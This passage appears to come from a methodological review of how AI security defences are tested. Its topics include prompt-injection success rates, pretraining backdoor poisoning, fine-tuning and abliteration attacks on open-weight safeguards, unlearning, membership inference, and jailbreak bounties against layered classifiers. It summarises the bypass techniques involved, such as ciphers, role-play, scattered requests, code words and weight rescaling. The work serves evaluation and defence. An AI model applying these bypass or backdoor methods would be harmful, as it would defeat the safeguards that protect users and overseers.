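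Comparing two defences takes more data than testing one. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need nearly 600 goals for each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A's 2% and B's 5% at one try. Larger differences are easier to detect. In one scenario in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. The intervals, 36–80% and 1–30%, are wide but don't overlap, so the difference is clear.

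Across all 21 scenarios, the same two models had similar rates, 8.3% for Claude and 11.1% for GPT. The ranking of the models tested varied a great deal between scenarios. Agreement between the rankings was 0.21, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A different choice of scenarios could therefore easily change which model ranked first overall.

A confidence interval doesn't account for attacks that the tester didn't run. In the November 2025 system card, Shade never succeeded in computer use against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic responded by promising to develop stronger attacks. Three months later, VentureBeat reported that attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, in a similar setting succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Opus 4.6 may have been more vulnerable, or the attack may have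 improved, in which case the earlier zero reflected the weakness of the old attack.

### Queries, computing time and money

Testers most often measure an attacker's budget in queries. This makes sense when the attacker uses a commercial service, which can limit queries and may notice repeated attempts. But the count leaves out work done elsewhere. An attacker can spend days searching for a successful prompt on a private copy of a model and then send the target only that prompt.

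The choice of unit can change which attack appears to take less effort. In the 2023 comparison, GCG produced one final answer per request, while Generation Exploitation produced 392. But with its usual settings, GCG runs the model 256,000 times to find a suffix, or about 650 times for each of those 392 answers. That ratio exaggerates the difference in computation, because GCG scores a short, fixed phrase in one pass through the model, whereas writing an answer takes a pass for each token. If the answers average 250 tokens, 392 of them take 98,000 passes, and GCG needs fewer than three times as many. Even this comparison is rough, because the passes differ in length.

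Computing time covers private searches and queries to the target. It depends on the hardware, the software and the size of the model, so a tester should report all three. Outsiders can't measure how much computation a commercial model uses to answer a query.

Attacks that need training raise another problem, because the attacker can train once and then use the result on many requests. Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, the candidate for a standard jailbreak attack, used 1,536 answers for each of 60 training requests, or 92,160 in all. Dividing that total among the 40 test requests adds about 2,300 answers to each one's budget of 512, while dividing it among 10,000 requests would add only about nine. The tester should therefore report training separately from the attempts on each request.

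Measuring an attacker's budget in money puts queries, rented processors and expert hours in the same unit, and lets evaluators compare the total with what the attacker stands to gain. In the coding test, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in about one attempt out of 180. At an invented price of 5 cents per attempt, a success would cost $9 on average. But an attacker interested in one of the 27 scenarios where all 200 attempts failed would have spent $10 and achieved nothing. Because prices change quickly, a dollar figure needs a date and the underlying counts so that readers can recalculate it.

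These measures may not match the budget of a real attacker. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setting their injection will appear in, and repeated attempts may expose them. This is a good reason to report results for small budgets too, but results for large budgets are still worth including because an attacker can often practise on a similar system without the target's owner noticing.

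### What two defences must share before they can be ranked

A fair comparison of two defences uses the same attack goals and the same definition of success for both. It needs enough goals to detect the difference that matters, and a judge whose error rates the tester has checked on each system. Both defences should protect the same underlying model. If they don't, the tester should report how often the attacks succeed on each model with its defence switched off.

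The attempts must also match in number, in what the attacker learns between them, and in how the tester combines them into a success rate. If the tester adapts the attacks, they should adapt them to each defence separately, with equal effort. Attacks developed on one system and transferred to others don't meet this condition. Anthropic warns that its results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the newer benchmark aren't directly comparable with those for the other models, because the attacks came from a competition in which contestants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro.

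The tester also has to say exactly which system was under attack. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its prompt injection tests to match what users would encounter, so an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer when a filter blocks a request. This makes the tests more realistic, but the results describe two models and a filter, so readers can't compare them with results for a single model. Two defended systems being compared should also lose a similar amount of utility, or the report should show both losses.

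Defences can sometimes be compared even when the attackers' budgets differ. With the newer fixed attacks, a single attempt succeeded against GPT 5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, while at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. Additional attempts can't lower this success rate, so Sol was more vulnerable to these attacks at both budgets. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without its additional safeguards but tested the rivals through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so that difference didn't favour Opus 5.

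A single pair of rates is rarely this decisive, so a tester can usually learn more by plotting each defence's ASR against the number of attempts. If one defence's curve stays below the other's by more than sampling error, that defence is better against the tested attacks at every budget on the graph. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the tester can rank the defences only for a stated budget.

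## Poisoning, released weights and data privacy: where testing is impractical

Most of the tests described so far attack a finished model, so another attempt takes fairly little computation. Poisoning happens during training, and an attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it, so a tester who imitates either attack may need a training run for every attempt. Tests of unlearning and data privacy have a related problem, because the tester needs to know what the model would be like without certain training data, and the direct way to find out is to train a second model without that data.

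### Poisoning

To test a defence against poisoning properly, a researcher has to train models on clean data and on poisoned data, each with and without the defence. Repeating each of these four combinations three times, to allow for chance, takes 12 training runs. Rando and colleagues point out that a single run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so hardly anyone can run this test on a leading model.

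Developers also train models in stages, first on web text (pretraining) and then with fine-tuning to make them helpful and harmless assistants. Fine-tuning may overwrite the effects of poisoned pretraining data, so a test that stops after pretraining may overstate the danger.

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to then. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish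 after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

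In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

These results don't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. The researchers chose gibberish output partly because it can be measured right after pretraining, and they didn't test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that follows. They describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. One study found that similar backdoors survived, but its larger models had trained on unusually little data. Another found that backdoors persist more often in large models, but those backdoors weren't inserted during pretraining. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent that misuses its tools in certain situations,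 might take more documents.

Nobody can check this much data by hand. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 6,500 years to read the largest model's 260 billion tokens. Sampling doesn't help much. If all the documents were the same length, the 250 poisoned documents would be hidden among about 155 million. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

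Very little is known about defences at this scale. Souly and colleagues tested only whether training on clean data gradually removes a backdoor, and left other defences to future work. They took a public model with 6.9 billion weights and trained it further on poisoned data, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, which slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they tried only three mixtures, too few to explain why.

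An automated filter could probably catch long runs of random tokens, but poison with another purpose may read like ordinary text. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model to respond to a particular prompt in a certain way without including that prompt in the training data, so searching the data for the trigger would find nothing. However, defenders have the advantage of moving second, since they can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents.

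For now, the best test is to plant a backdoor and see whether the defence finds or removes it. Researchers can do this with small models, or resume training from a saved copy of a public model, as in the German experiment. They should include recent kinds of poison, which most tests of backdoor defences have left out. A good result shows that the defence works against similar poison, but not that a particular large model has no backdoor. The tester doesn't know what trigger to look for, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible three-word phrases alone.

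### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, filters around the model offer no protection, because an attacker can run it without them. Researchers have therefore tried to make models tamper-resistant, meaning they stay safe even if someone fine-tunes them on harmful material.

The tester of such a model has to search over ways to train it. The choices include the learning rate (the size of each training step), the length of the warm-up (an initial period of smaller steps), how the learning rate changes afterwards, the data, and whether to train all the weights or only a small added set (a method called LoRA). With four learning rates, three warm-ups and two options for each of the others, there are 96 combinations, and running each five times takes 480 runs. The attack also has to search over billions of weights. Rando and colleagues estimate that this space often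 has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input space in an attack on an image classifier.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a tester can miss a successful combination of attack settings. The researchers re-tested two defences using models that the defences' creators had released. One of them, RepNoise, pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions towards random noise. Its creators reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

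The other defence, TAR, trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, tested it against 28 attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues studied a version meant to remove knowledge about biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology, where random guessing scores 25%.

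| Defence | What Qi and colleagues changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as with no defence |
| RepNoise | Used a popular training program instead of the creators' own | The attack broke the defence more consistently |
| TAR | Repeated three of the original attacks five times each | The best run of each scored over 60% on WMDP-Bio |
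| TAR | Lengthened the warm-up from 30 steps to 100, then gradually lowered the learning rate | The attack worked much more reliably |
| TAR, first version | Put the questions in the model's chat format, without retraining | The score rose from about 25% to over 45% |

The original figures for both defences fell within the range of the repeated runs, so they were reproducible but incomplete. An attacker can run the same program five times and keep the best model, so each defence should be judged by the attacker's best run.

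Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR had worked in the original tests. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. A longer warm-up keeps those early steps small. TAR had therefore made training unstable under some settings, and an attacker who knew this could choose other settings. The original paper had reported that LoRA largely broke the defence, but didn't emphasise this in its claims.

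Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to attackers with specified tools and budgets, as makers of safes do. One rating for safes means only that the safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A different approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

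O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than models with circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful processing inside the model. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences.

But a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When given the abstract of a relevant biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, and note that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more. Good training material may be harder to get,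 since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the result by changing how the same models store their calculations. In a language model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, the program multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If someone multiplies all the query weights by *α* and divides all the key weights by *α*, the products stay the same and so do the model's answers. Training, however, proceeds differently. Take a query weight *w* with gradient *g*, and a learning rate *η*. After rescaling, the weight is *αw* and its gradient is *g/α*, so one step of ordinary gradient descent changes *w*, measured on the original scale, by

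$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta g}{\alpha^{2}}$$

With *α* = 8, the query weights move 64 times less than before and the key weights 64 times more. The change requires only one pass through those weights and no data.

Rosati and colleagues then trained the models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, with three runs of each:

| Model | *α* | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
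| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the reported tamper resistance is simply an artifact of how the weights were stored. This goes too far. Rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions, but only about three fifths of its disadvantage on new questions, which test knowledge better. The comparison also applies a helpful rescaling only to the filtered model, although some value of *α* might help the unfiltered model learn faster too. And an attack of 293 steps is short compared with one of 10,000.

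The last row may matter more for testers. Rescaling made an unfiltered model look tamper-resistant although nobody had removed anything from it, and an attacker could reverse the change immediately. Testers should therefore include rescaling among the settings they search.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered the documents most related to medicine out of the training data. They also added one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured how much medical text an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, using whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after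 filtering and a standard unlearning method, and 2.09 million after the new method.

A twentyfold improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. The measure of success also matters a lot. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi's attacker cancelled out filtering with 0.1 million. But the studies differ in subject and model size, and one measured answers to difficult questions while the other measured how well the model predicted text, so we can't tell from these figures which filter was better.

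### Attacks without retraining, and shared benchmarks

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two defences, TAR and SEAM. Under SEAM, harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general abilities. One of the paper's attacks, abliteration, needs no gradients; it edits the weights to remove the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal.

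On one set of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration raised the success rate from 5% to 97% with no added defence, from 0% to 96% with SEAM, and from 4% to 62% with TAR. The attacker could try up to 96 versions of the edit for each request, but a single version chosen in advance using other requests still succeeded 84% of the time against SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that testing only against harmful retraining does not fully measure tamper resistance.

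Two groups have proposed shared benchmarks for tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 models. For each pair of attack and model, they tried 40 training configurations. Among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, they kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. Without that limit, the chosen configuration could produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to help anyone. On StrongREJECT's harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the strongest attack on every model scored above 0.74.

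TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Results for another defence, Booster, show why claims about a defence should state the attacker's budget. When the researchers tuned Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher for every version they tried.

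Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure a model throughout the attack instead of only at the end. At each step *t* they multiply safety, the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, by capability, its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t) \times \mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

which they approximate by testing the model every 100 steps. TAR came last of 11 models because it had lost most of its capability.

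This score is higher for defences that delay an attack, which is useful if training steps are expensive. But a model that stays safe for 400 steps and fails by step 500 can score well, even though the attacker ends up with a harmful model. The attacks in the main comparison also used one learning rate and lasted only 500 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which represent the most promising approach to tamper resistance, have no published score on either benchmark. Hossain and colleagues say their toolkit could evaluate such models, but they concentrated on defences that teach a model to refuse.

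The best available test is a search like TamperBench's, with repeated runs, rescaling, attacks that need no retraining and, for filtered models, relevant documents in the prompt. Even less thorough testing seems rare. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test what their models can do with the safeguards removed. No test before release can cover attacks that people invent afterwards, and by then the developer can't recall the weights.

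### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing the effect of some training data from a finished model. Researchers originally defined it for individual examples, requiring the result to be indistinguishable from a model that had never trained on the example. With a small classifier, they could test this by training such a model and comparing the two. Developers of language models now want to remove knowledge of whole subjects, such as biological weapons. That knowledge may be spread over many documents and overlap with ordinary biology, so it isn't clear which documents to leave out when training a comparison model, and the training is expensive.

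Many tests therefore check only whether the model still answers questions about the subject. But a model can retain knowledge it no longer produces for a particular prompt. The first version of TAR, for example, appeared to have no knowledge of the subject until Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format. Part of the improvement in its score could have been better guessing, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Scores above 60% after fine-tuning are harder to explain by guessing.

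A relearning test measures how quickly a model regains knowledge that was removed from it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers edited a secret out of a model in four ways, then trained the model on the secret again. They counted the training steps until it gave the secret with a probability above 90%. The unedited model needed two steps and the edited models needed between one and three, so editing had provided practically no protection. The model with the paper's own preferred edit needed one step.

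Fast relearning alone doesn't prove that the secret was still there, because training on the secret also teaches it. But in this case a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, still detected the secret perfectly after the edit.

Another way to tell whether a model is remembering or learning is to fine-tune it on unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles. Models that relied on circuit breakers quickly regained their biological knowledge, but models trained on filtered data didn't improve. If the articles had taught the missing facts, the filtered models would have learned them too, so the circuit breakers must have left the knowledge in place.

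A negative result from this kind of test is less informative. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few samples related to the forgotten subject fully restored the knowledge in its unlearned models, but unrelated samples did not. A tester who used only unrelated text would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Rosati and colleagues prove that even complete removal needn't make relearning slow. A simple case shows why. Suppose the correct answer *y* is always 1 or −1, and an earlier part of the model already computes a feature *φ* that equals *y*. The output is *wφ*, and someone removes the knowledge by setting *w* to 0. The output is now always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. With the loss ½(*wφ* − *y*)², the gradient at *w* = 0 is

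$$(w\varphi - y)\varphi = -y\varphi = -1$$

One step with a learning rate of 1 therefore sets *w* to 1 and restores every answer. The feature was there all along, so whether the knowledge was "gone" depends on which part of the model the tester examines. For someone worried about misuse, how quickly the knowledge can be recovered matters more.

A thorough tester would vary the prompts, probe the model's internal activity, and try to restore the knowledge by training on both related and unrelated text at many learning rates. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning once the researchers tried enough learning rates. Where possible, the tester should also include a model that never saw the material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. If every attempt fails, the knowledge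 is hard to recover by those methods, but it may still be in the weights.

The tester also has to check that the defence preserves related knowledge. TAR's second version no longer did better when Qi and colleagues changed the question format, but it often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

### Training-data privacy

To measure how well membership inference works against a model, researchers need records that were in the training data (members) and comparable records that weren't (non-members). With a small image classifier, they can get both by splitting one collection at random and training on half. Companies seldom disclose what their language models were trained on, so researchers have often assembled non-members afterwards, for example from texts published after the model's cut-off date.

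When members and non-members come from different periods, they differ in more than membership. Suppose a tester has 1,000 older articles as members and 1,000 newer ones as non-members, and 60% of the newer articles mention some recent event. A program that labels only those articles as non-members would be right about all the members and 600 of the non-members, or 80% of the articles, without using the model. Differences in source cause the same problem, because an attack may learn to distinguish a newspaper from a blog.

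This also invalidates tests of defences, because an attack that detects only dates will score the same whether or not the model has a privacy defence, so an effective defence would look useless.

It can be unclear whether a text is a member of a model's training set. Rando and colleagues give the example of a model that knows much of the plot of *Harry Potter*. It may have trained on the book, or only on reviews, fan discussions and Wikipedia pages. Developers may also add newer material in later training, so even a text published after the official cut-off could be a member. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the text and see whether its behaviour on it changes, but this is impractical for a large language model.

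Even when researchers control the data, they can measure the wrong thing. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni et al., 2024) re-examined defences that offer no mathematical guarantee. Many of the original evaluations used weak attacks or didn't adapt the attack to the defence. They also reported leakage averaged over all records, which can hide severe leakage from a few.

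Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and an attack identifies ten members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its expected accuracy is 50.25%, barely better than chance, even though ten people have lost their privacy completely. Carlini and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure that reveals this, the share of members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. If only one non-member in 1,000 may be wrongly flagged, random guessing finds about 0.1% of members, while this attack finds at least 1%. Aerni and colleagues' work suggests going further and measuring leakage from the most vulnerable records directly.

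Aerni and colleagues found much more leakage when they used stronger attacks, and the defences ranked in a completely different order. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), which summarises the study, says the earlier tests could underestimate leakage by orders of magnitude.

DP-SGD is a training method that limits how much each record can affect a training step and adds random noise. It comes with a mathematical privacy guarantee, but developers often avoid strong versions because they make the model less accurate. Aerni and colleagues carefully tuned a version to be about as accurate as the other defences they tested. This weakened its guarantee, but it still leaked less in practice than any of them.

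Researchers can run the best test on small models. They train many models on random parts of the same collection, adapt the attack to the defence, measure leakage from the most vulnerable records and compare the defence with DP-SGD. The results may not carry over to a language model trained on much of the web. The developer of such a model could set aside a random part of a collection before training, which would at least provide records of the same date and source that the model wasn't trained on. Comparing the two parts would reveal any general tendency to leak, but the developer still couldn't tell how much the model would have revealed about a particular person without that person's record in the training data.

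## Testing deployed systems from outside

Anyone with an account can attack a commercial chatbot, and each attempt takes only seconds. But outsiders don't know exactly which system is answering them, and the developer may change it within a week.

### Hidden layers, updates, patches and suspensions

A prompt may pass through an input filter, the model, an output filter and a check on the account before the user sees an answer. If a jailbreak fails, an outsider usually can't tell which layer stopped it and, unlike the developer, can't switch a layer off to find out. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a sample of jailbreak prompts on several versions of Anthropic's Claude. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against the model with its ordinary safety training, 2% with an added input filter, and 0.5% with an output filter as well, which is the only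 figure someone testing the finished product would have seen.

Rando and colleagues note that developers also update their services without announcing it. If one team measures an attack success rate of 20% in March and another runs the same attack in June and gets 5%, the second team may have made a mistake, or the developer may have changed something. Outsiders can't tell which, because they no longer have access to the March system. Comparisons between two services have the same problem if one of them changes during the test. Running a fixed set of prompts at the start and end can reveal a large change, but not its cause.

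Some updates are patches against attacks that researchers have reported. These protect users, but they make progress hard to measure. The attacks on an old list will succeed less often over time, even if new attacks are as easy to find as before. And if researchers report an attack before publishing it, readers may be unable to reproduce the result.

A service may also suspend accounts that keep sending forbidden requests, as OpenAI did to the researchers who developed IHO. Suspended testers make fewer attempts than they planned. If testers avoid strict services for this reason, readers learn least about those services. An exemption lets the test continue, but suspension is itself a defence, so the exempt tester is attacking a weaker system than a criminal would face.

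### Why developers use layers

Developers of layered safeguards don't usually promise to stop every attack. Sharma and colleagues compare their filters to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but an attack has to get through every slice. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) likewise aim to make attacks harder rather than prevent them outright. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains why even a delay is useful. A new capability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, so strong safeguards on the leading models give society time to prepare before criminals can easily get that capability elsewhere.

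Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits an explanation of the properties of household chemicals but forbids instructions for purifying restricted ones. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Other steps translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One reads the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway.

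The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the forbidden requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to make a weapon, and that only a universal jailbreak would provide it.

### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 by using a single jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them. For most of the programme, they could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail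 as a model without safeguards would give.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best report answered five.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a partial one would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic paid for partial success, but its headline result did not count it. Each of the ten questions was answered in at least four reports, so a group that pooled its jailbreaks could have met the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues doubt that many of these answers would have helped an attacker much. The most successful participants had often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drawn out very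 long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details.

Sharma and colleagues also offer a simple model of why partial success may not be enough. In its most basic form, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, based on the best participant's record. An attacker who needs detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process succeeds 0.6% of the time if the chances are independent. But an attacker who already knows nine of the steps succeeds 60% of the time, so the model is of little use for judging people with some expertise.

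One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical to release. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, but the test used a fixed set of prompts.

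In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's online account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past the system on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

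Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while on its real service it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and fix the weaknesses those users had found. Leaving them unchanged made the challenge less realistic but meant that everyone attacked the same system.

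Gray Swan also runs a public contest. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that it is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

### The later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. One scatters the pieces of a request through a longer, harmless text. The other makes the model answer in code words, which the output classifier can't interpret without seeing the prompt. Two such attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

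Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, the next version used a small classifier to pick out suspicious exchanges for a larger one to check. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe of the protected model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation.

The table shows how each version did in Anthropic's bounties. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

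| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The final version had the fewest vulnerabilities per query, but the evidence that it is safer than the first is fairly weak. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together are better evidence of progress, because they had eight vulnerabilities, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the classifiers protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and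 rewards along the way.

The bounty's count of zero universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system also depends on who tested it. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The clearest improvement is in cost. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the final version flagged only 0.05% of queries.

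### Expert hours as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so it also measures how long its experts take to find one. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break, and the later one took more than seven hours.

Safeguards have improved unevenly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, contrasts five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and the institute attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

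How long an expert takes to break a system depends heavily on what the expert already knows. The first system took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked on it, while the second took seven hours because it needed a new one. If someone published the new attack and the developer didn't patch it, the next person might break the second system in 10 minutes too. The seven hours therefore measure the time it took to find the attack, and only one person has to find it.

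The time an attack takes also depends on who the expert is. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. Its comparison gives only one time per system, so readers can't tell how much another expert's time would differ. Better tools can also let experts work faster, so times from different years may not be comparable.

The estimated time needed to break a system depends on whose hours are counted. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants together spent 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak. The winning team of two had at most seven days, or 168 hours each. Counting only successful attackers makes a system look easier to break, because it leaves out the hours of everyone who worked for weeks and found nothing. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they reported that the universal jailbreaks for their oldest system took an average of 27 hours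 to find.

Even the total number of hours participants spent on the first bounty is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short periods and counted those in which a participant used the system. They then adjusted the totals to fit the hours participants reported. The logs miss time spent planning attacks away from the computer, and participants may exaggerate their hours.

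An alternative is to measure how much an attack costs in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while testers did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing all four under identical conditions makes the comparison fairer than one between separate bounties, but the test gives only a minimum cost for the two models that were not broken.

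### Layers that fail together

Whether a second layer is worth having depends on which attacks it stops. If two filters miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of attacks, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both filters miss

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then 5.5% of attacks get past both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09), compared with 1% if the misses were independent. The second filter then stops only 45% of the attacks that get past the first, instead of 90%.

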